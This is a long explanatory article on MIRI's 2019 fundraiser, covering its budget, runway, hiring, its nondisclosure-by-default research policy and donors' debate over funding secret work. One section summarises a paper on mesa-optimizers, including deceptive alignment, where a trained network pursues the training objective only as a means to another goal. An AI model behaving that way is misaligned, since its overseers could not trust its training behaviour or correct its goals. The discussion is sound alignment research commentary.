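# MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser: Its Finances and Research Under a Policy of Nondisclosure

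## Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, 2017–2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. According to Leo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. In December 2019 Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, asked donors for $1 million. Donors could read MIRI's budget, but most of the research their money would support was private under a policy announced a year earlier.

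MIRI's public message today is mainly about policy. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) argues on MIRI's behalf that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert an AI catastrophe. In 2018, MIRI planned to solve the technical problem, largely in private.

### Agent Foundations

MIRI's older research, Agent Foundations, is mathematical and mostly public. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing would be enough, because a system smarter than its designers may find strategies that no designer thought to test. They thought designers would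 also need a formal account of the problem the system was solving.

Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but a programmer who lacks the idea of it will struggle to explain why a practical shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for general intelligence.

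*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) is a good example of what this research produced. It addresses a gap in probability theory, which handles uncertainty about the world well but uncertainty about mathematics badly. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from any truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is absurd for anyone who has not yet calculated it.

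Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems while traders look for patterns in the prices that they can exploit. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can earn unlimited profits. This condition implies many other properties. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a given late digit being a 7. The paper includes an algorithm that meets the condition, which Garrabrant and colleagues called "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold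 only in the long run.

### Deconfusion

In November, MIRI (2018) published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a long post in which Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained why an institute worried about human extinction would produce an impractical algorithm. The purpose was "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

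His first example was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out coherent concepts that he only had to learn. His other example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena by intuition, but he could convey that intuition only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it, and expressed it in three lines.

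Soares compared the state of alignment research to Faraday's work on electromagnetism, which came before Maxwell's equations. He could not yet say precisely what it meant to "aim" an AI system at a task, or why a hunter-gatherer's confused belief in a forest full of spirits counts as a model of the real world when a chess program's representation of the board does not. Logical induction was a success by this standard because it gave MIRI a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody there had been able to write down a few years earlier.

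### The new research directions

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work that had the same aim as the first but used different tools. It grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein and involved building software to test intuitions. Soares disclosed three themes of this work.

The most ambitious research project was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning, measures a model's error, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats. Nobody designs the resulting inner workings, and they are hard to understand. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but it produced brains that like ice cream and invent birth control. Soares feared that a system trained hard towards one target might likewise end up pursuing another. MIRI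 wanted a method as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect the new methods to compete on speed or convenience, and Soares said they would not be used to sort cat pictures any time soon.

MIRI also hoped to find parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The remaining theme was experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet modeled in software. Staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose strict type system catches many errors before a program runs.

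The post contained no algorithm, experiment or result from this work. Soares conceded that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Bensinger linked to the post on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). In a comment there, Charlie Steiner doubted that any choice of model could stay simple, since anything that recognises cats is going to be complicated. Neither side could take the discussion much further without details of the research.

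### The policy and the reasons for it

In the spring of 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, might arrive sooner than they had thought. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said that exploratory work would stay non-public at least through late 2017, partly to avoid hastening AGI. The practice spread, and a November 2018 post made it a general rule. Under this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit from the release. MIRI continued to publish some Agent Foundations work. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), an article on the news site Axios, called the policy the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to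 worries about openness.

Soares gave several reasons, the first of which was urgency. He thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and did not know how much time was left. He also expected that some confusions could be resolved only after others, so every month spent on explanation would delay all the deconfusion work that came after.

He also thought that outsiders would lose little, because machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI had written them. He compared most of the current research to Faraday's rambling journal, and thought practical scientists could wait until it was formalized, as Maxwell had formalized Faraday's ideas.

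Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain the danger of aiding capabilities (what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they are safe). In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single approximate number. For example, if a number is between 4 and 9, the computer gives its square root as the range from 2 to 3. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but does not make anything faster. Soares thought that if alignment research yielded insights of that kind, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. His second example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot by itself identify a picture of a cat and an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. A successful theory of alignable optimization might resemble either one, and Soares did not believe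 that anyone could tell which at the time of discovery. He concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its results, perhaps very slow.

Soares wrote that this worry made MIRI's researchers, himself included, "flinch away" from having ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. Staff reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. Before MIRI made privacy the default, researchers had felt obliged to judge an idea's safety before telling a colleague; now they could wait until they were considering wide release. David Manheim, another commenter on Bensinger's post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where specialists avoid discussing defences in public for fear of prompting an attacker.

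The last reason Soares gave was focus, which he did not consider major on its own. Early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, and startup founders speak well of working in stealth. He thought researchers underestimate how much they think about how their work will look to others.

### The costs MIRI expected

Soares expected nondisclosure to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, it would get less criticism and fewer ideas from outside, and people elsewhere would not be able to build on its insights as they appeared. Prospective donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved support. Secrecy would also cause social friction and be a nuisance to maintain. He hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring, chiefly through workshops and internships, and he was not very worried about slowing down other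 researchers. He did not expect to offset the other drawbacks.

Nondisclosure soon disrupted MIRI's tracking of its own progress as well. For several years MIRI had predicted its progress in each area of public research on a five-point scale and later graded the outcome. For 2018, the grade fell below the prediction in three of the five areas. Scott Garrabrant, who made the predictions, had expected less of the year's research to stay private, and MIRI warned readers in its *2018 in review* (2019) not to take the grades as a measure of overall progress. MIRI made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

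Soares wrote that these costs were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years before. By now, many other people were working on persuading the field to take AI risk seriously, so MIRI could leave that to them, and money was less of a constraint. Some of that money, however, had come from publishing, which let outside experts review the work, as they could not do with unpublished results. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 with strong reservations, in part because the foundation had difficulty judging the technical quality of the research. A highly regarded machine learning researcher then reviewed the logical induction work very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* names that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, though the foundation remained sceptical of the research as a whole.

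### Danger and exposition

Soares said he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not making an argument that should persuade every rational reader, so it would be unfair to hold him to the standard of a proof. Still, his reasons do not all support the same policy.

Only the capabilities risk is a reason to withhold a result already written down. Haste, focus and the low value of half-formed ideas are reasons not to write papers, and MIRI could have addressed all three by posting rough notes online and declining to explain them. Donald Hobson suggested something similar in the LessWrong comments. He proposed posting the scraps once someone is confident they are safe, because dedicated students will read them anyway. The Faraday analogy supports his suggestion, since Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday and could not have done so if Faraday had kept his work private until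 somebody distilled it. Soares might reply that MIRI intended to do Maxwell's part itself, but that would be a big risk for a small team.

It is also not obvious that writing was such a drain. In a footnote to its 2017 strategy update, MIRI had judged that writing up results would often be worth the effort. Soares himself remarked that the logical induction paper's authors became less confused as they wrote it.

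Self-censorship is a better argument for keeping research private by default, because researchers who shy away from potentially dangerous ideas need to be assured of privacy before they have them. The evidence was thin, since it came from MIRI staff's reports about their own thinking, but the mechanism is believable. However, this argument only supports keeping a result private until someone has checked it. MIRI's policy went further, normally keeping even harmless results internal unless releasing them promised a particular benefit to safety.

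Calling the research useless to outsiders is in tension with calling it potentially dangerous. Both can be true if an idea has no use today but becomes powerful in ten years, which is roughly what Soares believed. But that reasoning gives no natural point at which to publish. Soares acknowledged that late release leaves others less time to build on a result and makes duplicated work more likely. He also granted that the capabilities risk matters less if AGI is close, which is when speed matters most. He answered that MIRI did not know whether AGI was close and should not adopt a policy that was safe in only one of the two cases. That is reasonable, but it rests the case for a blanket default more on uncertainty than on any known hazard.

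Under MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default, a donor who saw no results could not tell whether MIRI was withholding a dangerous result, had a harmless one nobody had found time to write up, or had no result. By contrast, the alignment company Conjecture later adopted a policy that required someone to decide whether each internal project was secret, private or public.

### The hiring plan and the money behind it

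MIRI also needed more staff for its new research directions. Agent Foundations had depended on a rare kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers could contribute to the software work. When it opened its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. The top fundraising target, $1.25 million, would leave MIRI with enough reserves to operate for a year and a half, even if it hired faster than planned.

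Donors gave twice that. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports a final count of $2,504,625 from 358 donors, 66% of it in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about $764,000. An anonymous Ethereum investor had already given $1.01 million in May, and the first $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy had arrived in October. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) put the year's total at $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the figure for 2016. Another anonymous Ethereum investor gave $1.02 million in 2018.

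Much of MIRI's 2017 fundraising success was luck. Cryptocurrency prices peaked that December, and MIRI later described the year's fundraising as an outlier. Its spending then grew faster than its staff. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about a third more than it had projected, with much of the excess going to recruitment workshops, internships and a new office. By May 2019 it had hired three of the ten researchers it planned to hire, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and thought the total would most likely be six to eight by the end of the year.

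## What the December 2019 post told donors

MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million in a blog post by Bourgon and ran the fundraiser from December 2 to December 31. Donors could compare his financial and staffing figures with MIRI's earlier forecasts, but he could describe most of the research only in general terms.

### The budget

MIRI expected to spend around $6 million in 2019. A year earlier, MIRI (2018) had forecast between $4.4 million and $5.5 million, with $4.8 million as its best guess. In a footnote, Bourgon acknowledged that the total fell outside this range but said it matched the higher end of estimates MIRI had revised internally in early 2019. MIRI had therefore anticipated the overrun for most of the year, but Bourgon did not say what caused it.

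One-off costs and higher pay are more likely than hiring to explain why MIRI spent more than it originally forecast. The forecast left out one-off costs such as moving to a new office, which MIRI did in January 2019. MIRI had also raised some salaries and begun to pay competitive rates for senior engineers. Most of its growth in spending since 2017 did come from doubling its staff, and the number of new researchers accounted for nearly all the uncertainty in the forecast. But MIRI hired fewer than the ten researchers it was aiming for, and the top of the forecast range presumably allowed for all ten.

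The institute's tax filings, on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page, are consistent with this account. They show expenses of $6.05 million in 2019, about $2.4 million more than in 2018, and salaries account for a little over half of the increase. Kmett, the Haskell developer, earned $428,513, more than three times as much as Soares.

For 2020, MIRI planned to spend between $6.4 million and $7.4 million, with a best guess of $6.8 million. About $5.5 million of that was for people: $3.56 million for research staff, interns and contractors, $1.4 million for other staff, and $0.51 million for researchers it had yet to hire. Running an office would cost about $0.8 million more, just over half of it for rent. MIRI had 30 employees, 20 of them researchers, and each employee cost about $142,000 a year on average. The whole budget comes to $340,000 per researcher because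 it also covers other staff and the office.

### How long the money would last

Bourgon wanted MIRI to start 2020 with enough in reserve for 1.25 to 1.5 years, and said that raising $1 million would achieve this. At $6.8 million a year, the aim works out as follows:

- 1.25 years × $6.8 million = $8.5 million
- 1.5 years × $6.8 million = $10.2 million

The middle of that range is $9.35 million, or about 1.4 years of runway. Advice to donors that month gave the same figure for MIRI's cash and pledged funding. The match is so exact that the figure may come from MIRI's target, in which case it already includes the $1 million MIRI was still trying to raise.

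Without the $1 million, MIRI would have had between $7.5 million and $9.2 million, enough for roughly 1.1 to 1.35 years. The entire fundraiser would cover less than eight weeks of spending. MIRI was in no danger of running out of money in 2020, and Bourgon did not suggest otherwise. He argued that a larger cushion would give MIRI the confidence to make salary commitments and move quickly on good candidates.

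The fundraiser raised about $601,000, and MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* gives reserves of 1.2 to 1.4 years at the start of 2020, which supports the arithmetic. Missing the goal by $400,000 shortened MIRI's runway by about three weeks.

The runway estimate also depended on a spending forecast, and MIRI regularly spent more than it forecast. In 2018 it spent about a third more than projected, and in 2019 about a quarter more than its best guess. In 2020 it spent $7.72 million, according to ProPublica, again above the top of its range. At that rate, $9.35 million would last 1.2 years.

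MIRI had also quietly relaxed its rule for setting the fundraising goal. In 2018, it thought it should raise enough each year to pay for the next. Its 2019 revenue, including the fundraiser, was $4.76 million, about $2 million less than the 2020 budget. Under the old rule, the goal should have been roughly $2.6 million. A target of $1 million meant spending some of its savings, which is reasonable for an organisation with enough to cover more than a year, but it left MIRI more dependent on its next large grant.

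A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI (2019) had cross-posted the appeal, asked whether MIRI knew of any large grants that were likely to arrive but were not yet on the fundraiser's progress bar. Bourgon replied that the reserve estimate already included every grant MIRI knew it would receive or was very likely to receive, but not those whose approval, size or structure was uncertain.

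The grants he had counted presumably included Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) grant, worth $2,652,500 over two years, since the foundation had finished increasing it in November. MIRI's *April 2020 newsletter* (2020) announced another $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. This was MIRI's largest grant to date and more than seven times the fundraising goal.

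Bourgon was prudent not to count money that MIRI might never get. But his reply did not discuss how likely a grant of that size was. A donor choosing between MIRI and another charity needed to know this, because such a grant would greatly reduce the difference that a small donation could make.

### Hiring

At the end of 2017, MIRI set out to add around ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February 2020. This would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. Bourgon wrote that donors had helped MIRI double the team, which is a slight exaggeration if the nine additions took it from 11 to 20. He expected MIRI to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

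The new staff's backgrounds suited MIRI's shift towards software. Jeremy Schlatter had worked as an engineer at Google and OpenAI, where he contributed to a program that played the video game Dota 2. Evan Hubinger had designed a programming language called Coconut. Rafe Kennedy had been doing independent research on existential risk and had earlier worked at a data science startup.

MIRI usually found its recruits through workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. It held eight in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. MIRI's page about them describes several days of talks, classes and long conversations at a former bed-and-breakfast on the Californian coast. Staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, jointly ran the sessions, which covered habits of thought, forecasting, possible research paths and competing views of where the technical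 problems lie. Many participants came from functional programming, the style of programming Haskell is known for. MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world.

MIRI gained only one full-time employee and four interns directly from the eight workshops held in 2018, and it thought around ten other participants had good prospects of joining within a year. The research team grew by five in 2019. MIRI also counted it as a success when participants went to work for other AI safety organisations.

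For some participants, the workshop was also part of a job application. MIRI might pay a programmer to do a trial project, invite them to a workshop, and decide afterwards whether to make an offer. One unsuccessful applicant found it awkward to be there as both a participant and an applicant, and MIRI's recruiter agreed.

Still, the workshops partly offset the harm that Soares had expected nondisclosure to do to hiring. MIRI and the attendees could judge each other from a few days of conversation, not just from published papers. Most donors had no such opportunity. MIRI did not carry out its plan for ten workshops in 2020, and held its last one before the COVID-19 pandemic.

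### The research that readers could check

Bourgon listed four major write-ups from 2019. The most substantial was a paper on how an AI system might come to pursue a goal different from the one its makers trained it on.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) begins by defining an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on some objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a neural network's internal numbers for those that perform well on the training objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

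Most networks that gradient descent finds may do a task well without searching for anything, as a bottle cap does. But planning is useful for many tasks, so training might also produce a network that plans. There would then be two optimizers, the training process and the network, and the programmers would have chosen only the training process's objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, taking "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

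"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates how an agent can learn the wrong objective with an example about navigating mazes. The agent scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that learned to reach doors would get a perfect score, but so would one that learned to reach red things, so the scores can't show which objective it learned. If it learned to reach red things and is then put in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it will navigate expertly to the red objects instead of the doors.

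Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching the network's objective to the training objective "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers want. In the maze, even if the programmers wanted the agent to reach a door and rewarded it for doing so, the agent could still fail because it had learned a different objective.

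The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which the network understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. It would do well throughout training, so its good behaviour would not be evidence that it had the right goal.

The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiments. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise were "very poorly understood", and they offered human evolution only as an evocative analogy. But anyone could examine their definitions and look for flaws. Soares had expressed a similar fear about gradient descent in 2018. The paper turned that fear into concepts other people could use, and MIRI was pleased with how much discussion and research had followed elsewhere.

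"Risks from Learned Optimization" is less impressive as evidence of what MIRI achieved in 2019. MIRI had already listed the paper as forthcoming in November 2018, and Garrabrant counted its ideas when he graded MIRI's progress for that year. Hubinger was an intern at MIRI during the project, and three of his four co-authors were outside collaborators. Researchers from other organisations, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, commented on drafts. The strongest item on MIRI's list therefore came from open collaboration, which its private projects had largely given up.

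The other three write-ups were more modest:

- *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, argues that alignment researchers should give priority to approaches that work well without the AI having a model of human beings.
- *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Ben Levinstein, concerns decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose. They had presented it in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* had now accepted a lightly edited version.
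- The *Alignment Research Field Guide* gives practical advice to individual researchers and new research groups.

The paper's acceptance by a leading philosophy journal is useful outside evidence of quality, but the work was at least two years old. So two of the four major write-ups largely reflected research from before 2019, and a third was a guide to doing research.

MIRI also described some of its researchers' work. Hubinger planned to study inner alignment within "amplification", a proposal for training more capable AI systems by having people work with the help of existing ones. Abram Demski had been treating learning and decision-making as separate problems, but now wanted to approach decisions through learning theory. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, was already working that way. She had designed a learning algorithm that can call on a human adviser to help it avoid traps, mistakes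 it could never recover from, and had proved a limit on how far its performance falls short of the best possible.

Kmett was trying to make programming languages that are fast and that let people prove mathematically what programs will do. He had moved to Berkeley to work more closely with the rest of the team, and he helped with its engineering projects. But he kept some of his own work public because he needed outside feedback.

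Bourgon warned donors against judging the private research by the public research. He wrote that the published pieces were snapshots of what particular people were doing and did not necessarily reflect the views or focus of anyone else at MIRI. MIRI managed its researchers lightly, and they followed their own ideas about what the alignment problem required, especially on the mathematical side. A more basic reason for caution was that the published work was mostly mathematics, philosophy and exposition, and little of it came from the software-heavy research that MIRI was hiring engineers to do.

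### Soares's report on the private research

Soares described that research to donors in a few paragraphs. He reported that progress in 2019 had been "slower than expected", though steady, and that each week he felt less confused than the week before. Typically, he and his colleagues would find that they could not do something they wanted to, stare at the difficulty for hours, then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly.

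His only example was order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies relations such as "greater than" and "comes before", including cases where two things cannot be ranked. The researchers might notice that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Parts of their thinking that had seemed separate would then turn out to be the same, making the whole simpler. Soares did not name the three problems, and he added "or something along those lines", so a reader cannot be sure that order theory was the tool in any real case. He acknowledged that the description was extremely abstract.

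Soares was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion, and had expected more exciting results by then. He pointed out that such research often goes years without a sizeable result and can then advance very quickly. He thought MIRI was on a productive track and would have results it was more excited about "before too long".

The admission of slow progress is the most credible part of the report, because MIRI had little reason to invent bad news while asking for donations. Six months earlier, in its review of 2018, MIRI had called progress on the new directions "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", although slower than it would have liked. It put the delay down partly to the usual difficulties of software development. By December 2019 progress had fallen below expectations, and the trouble Soares described was conceptual. Being unsure how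 to think about the subject nearly three years into a project is more serious than late software, which more engineers can sometimes fix, though it is also what one would expect of a project whose stated purpose was to become less confused.

The good news is much harder to assess. Researchers may feel less confused every week as they close in on a major discovery, but they can also feel that way while building a neat theory of the wrong thing. Logical induction had also once been private progress, and outsiders came to believe in it because they could read the theorem. Soares gave them nothing comparable, and he didn't say what kind of result he expected or by what date. "Before too long" is too vague for anyone to show later that it was wrong. Garrabrant's old five-point predictions were crude but could be proved wrong, and MIRI had stopped making them.

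MIRI wanted the money to hire more researchers and engineers, who it believed would bring faster progress. Yet by Soares's account, much of the lost time had gone on repairing his own understanding. It is not obvious that ten new colleagues would speed that up, and they might even slow it down, since someone has to teach them. MIRI answered that it had found good ways to improve its understanding through experiments, which engineers could build and run. That could well have been true, but donors could not check because the experiments were also private.

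## How donors and commentators judged the secrecy, 2018–2020

Computer scientists routinely post new papers online for free. In November 2018 Axios reported that MIRI had become the first research organisation in the field to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, cautiously welcomed the move. He thought it useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about what happens when a research group does this. The question was relevant to OpenAI, whose charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

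MIRI's donors were in a harder position than Clark because they were funding the experiment. The most detailed case against donating came from a sympathetic critic, a pseudonymous donor who had been a summer fellow at the institute and had given to it for many years. Each December he published a long review of AI safety organisations for other donors, which compared each organisation's output with its spending. He declined to give to MIRI in 2018 and 2019.

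### A donor's dilemma

The reviewer had known since 2017 that MIRI was doing some private research, but had expected it to supplement the existing programmes. He had not expected nearly everything to become secret. In his view, MIRI published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few pieces, mostly blog posts explaining its thinking.

He found this awkward because donors create a bad incentive whether or not they fund secret research. If they refuse to fund research they cannot read, they encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to raise money. If they fund anyone who says the work is too important to show, they will eventually fund charlatans. He granted that MIRI was just the sort of organisation that might need extreme secrecy. If secret research was a necessary step towards safe AI, somebody had to do it, and he could not name anyone much better suited.

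But MIRI might have kept quiet for reasons other than having made dangerous discoveries. It might have failed to produce anything worth publishing. Its staff might have enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might have been doing something wrong and hoping nobody would notice. In 2019 he added that the researchers' evident intelligence suggested they at least believed in their work, but he took limited comfort from this because talented, reclusive teams have spent years on pointless projects before.

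Honest error is the most serious of these possibilities for MIRI. Even a donor who is sure that Soares and his colleagues were sincere can worry that nobody outside MIRI could tell them if they were wrong.

The reviewer also worried about the rest of the field. He thought AI safety grows when researchers identify interesting problems, which attract newcomers, and then solve some of them, which earns the credibility to attract more. Hidden results neither attract newcomers nor earn credibility. One commenter was amused that the reviewer complained in successive paragraphs that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding the field's best research. These complaints are consistent because he did not know which was true, and secrecy was harmful in both cases. Donors would be wasting money if the research was poor, and other researchers would be missing something valuable if it was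 good.

He already saw signs of isolation in decision theory, where MIRI's work was public. Two academic philosophers had criticised the institute's preferred theory, and he thought their main objections were mistaken. But the philosophers persuaded him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking, and he suspected that secrecy had since made the isolation worse.

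An online question session in November 2019 illustrates how the secrecy limited discussion of MIRI's research. A MIRI researcher, speaking for himself, invited questions about anything but warned that there was much he could not answer. He could describe his private research only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related software. The discussion got much further when someone asked why academics doubted MIRI's decision theory. He admitted it was tricky to disagree with the most obvious experts, though he found their criticisms unpersuasive.

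Other participants then worked out that the two sides were partly answering different questions. Philosophers mostly ask what makes a decision rational, while AI safety researchers ask what decision procedure to build into a machine. One participant was sympathetic to causal decision theory, on which the rational action is the one expected to cause the most value, but he did not want anyone to build an AI system that always followed it. Strangers could sort this out in a comment thread because both sides had published their arguments, but they could not do the same for the software research.

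### Ways to vouch for secret work

The reviewer suggested that donors could fund secret research by people of impeccable character whose moral code they understood and trusted, but he did not think MIRI's staff, or the staff of many other organisations, met that standard. He also suggested that employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves, though he offered this more as a hope than a plan.

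His best proposal was for major donors to become insiders. They would read the private research, check that it deserved support, and endorse it so that smaller donors could rely on their judgment. Alternatively, MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. He joked that if MIRI had already adopted this arrangement, it hadn't told him, which at least reassured him that it could keep secrets.

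The proposal fits his view of charity funding, which he modelled on the growth of companies. He thought a new organisation should get its money from people who know it well. As it builds a record that strangers can verify, it can turn to a larger pool of less expert donors, much as a startup later sells shares to the public. Under nondisclosure, MIRI was moving in the opposite direction. It was an established institute still appealing to the public for money, but only insiders could judge its recent work.

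Open Philanthropy had relied on a single outside expert's opinion of logical induction when it increased its support for MIRI in 2017, and an expert could have reviewed the private work in the same way under a promise of confidentiality. But each extra reader would have added some risk of a leak, and MIRI would have had to find someone competent to judge the research and willing to say so if it was bad.

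Small donors would also have had to trust the insiders. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had already complained that Open Philanthropy was not open about how it chose projects and set amounts, and noted that its $3.75 million grant to MIRI was more than double what the European Research Council gives a researcher in a starting grant.

MIRI could also have described its secret projects without revealing their contents, as a reader suggested years later in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. For projects too dangerous to explain, the reader proposed that MIRI give the hours spent, the general type of work, and whether the project was still going. It could describe the others more fully, with their costs. Someone who worked for MIRI replied that the institute had adopted its closed-by-default stance for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it didn't publish exhaustive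 lists of its outputs and spending. In 2019 such a list would have revealed very little, and donors could have used it to tell active projects from abandoned ones.

### The replies

The longest reply to the 2019 review came from a commenter who had favoured donating to MIRI for years and still did. He had never relied on its technical papers, most of which confused him. He trusted MIRI because its overall view of AI seemed coherent and because it had recognised early that AI could threaten human survival. *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series of posts by Garrabrant and Demski on agents that are part of the world they are reasoning about, finally made the research agenda clear to him. He thought he had mostly wasted the effort he put into the earlier papers, so he did not mind if MIRI went quiet for three or four years before explaining itself again.

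The commenter considered deliberate abuse unlikely. He said MIRI had been cautious about publishing long before 2018, even when it had real results, and had taken almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction. He also said Soares claimed to have privately solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an agent can justify building successors that reason as it does. Soares had not published the solution, but the commenter was sure he was telling the truth.

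Outsiders could check logical induction once MIRI released it, but they had only Soares's word for the tiling result. His honesty makes fraud less likely, but an honest researcher can still make a mistake in a proof or overrate its importance.

The commenter also doubted that outsiders had checked MIRI's research much when it was public. He said most academics and companies had ignored it. A few independent thinkers, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged with it, but they mostly said they did not see why it would work, and he did not expect them to prove that it would fail. When another reader reminded him of Open Philanthropy's favourable view of logical induction, he accepted the point and said he would like MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

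The reviewer had the better argument. Outside checks were rare, but one had affected where millions of dollars went. Publication also let sceptics make specific criticisms. Someone else in the discussion linked to an assessment by Open Philanthropy's lead on technical AI grants, who gave MIRI's older style of mathematical research around a 10% chance of proving very helpful. Donors could dispute that estimate, but nobody outside MIRI could produce a comparable one for the new research directions.

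They also disagreed about Soares's admission that progress had been slow. The reviewer gave it little weight because he thought an organisation's rating of its own progress mostly reflects how optimistic or sales-minded it is. The commenter answered that a discouraging report is less suspicious than a cheerful one, and he believed MIRI's staff held themselves to a high standard of literal truth. The reviewer's point is sound for a donor comparing MIRI with other charities, since a modest institute and a boastful one may have achieved the same amount. It is weaker for a donor comparing the admission with MIRI's own, more cheerful review six months earlier.

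The commenter had confidence in MIRI but thought secrecy was harming public discussion. He wrote that people working on existential risk could see good reasons to keep quiet but were not planning for how discussion would continue once they did. He expected this to make coordination harder and to prevent some pleasant surprises. Without Soares's short report, he would have had to act as though this large part of MIRI did not exist. He feared learning, after about five years, that the researchers had gradually come to see their approach as doomed. In another discussion, he guessed that a research group should go at most about five years without sharing something others could build on.

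A researcher funded by MIRI offered a different defence, arguing that donors could fairly judge an organisation on its public output alone but should not disqualify it for also having private output. The researcher compared the private work to a charity's administration, which donors also fund without seeing, and argued that the public results might still be worth the money.

That is a good argument against an automatic rule, but it does not help MIRI much. Administration supports a charity's visible work, while MIRI's private research was largely a separate product, and the one it was expanding. A donor who counted only the published work would have weighed a few papers and posts against about $6 million of spending in 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, spent $2 million that year and published much more.

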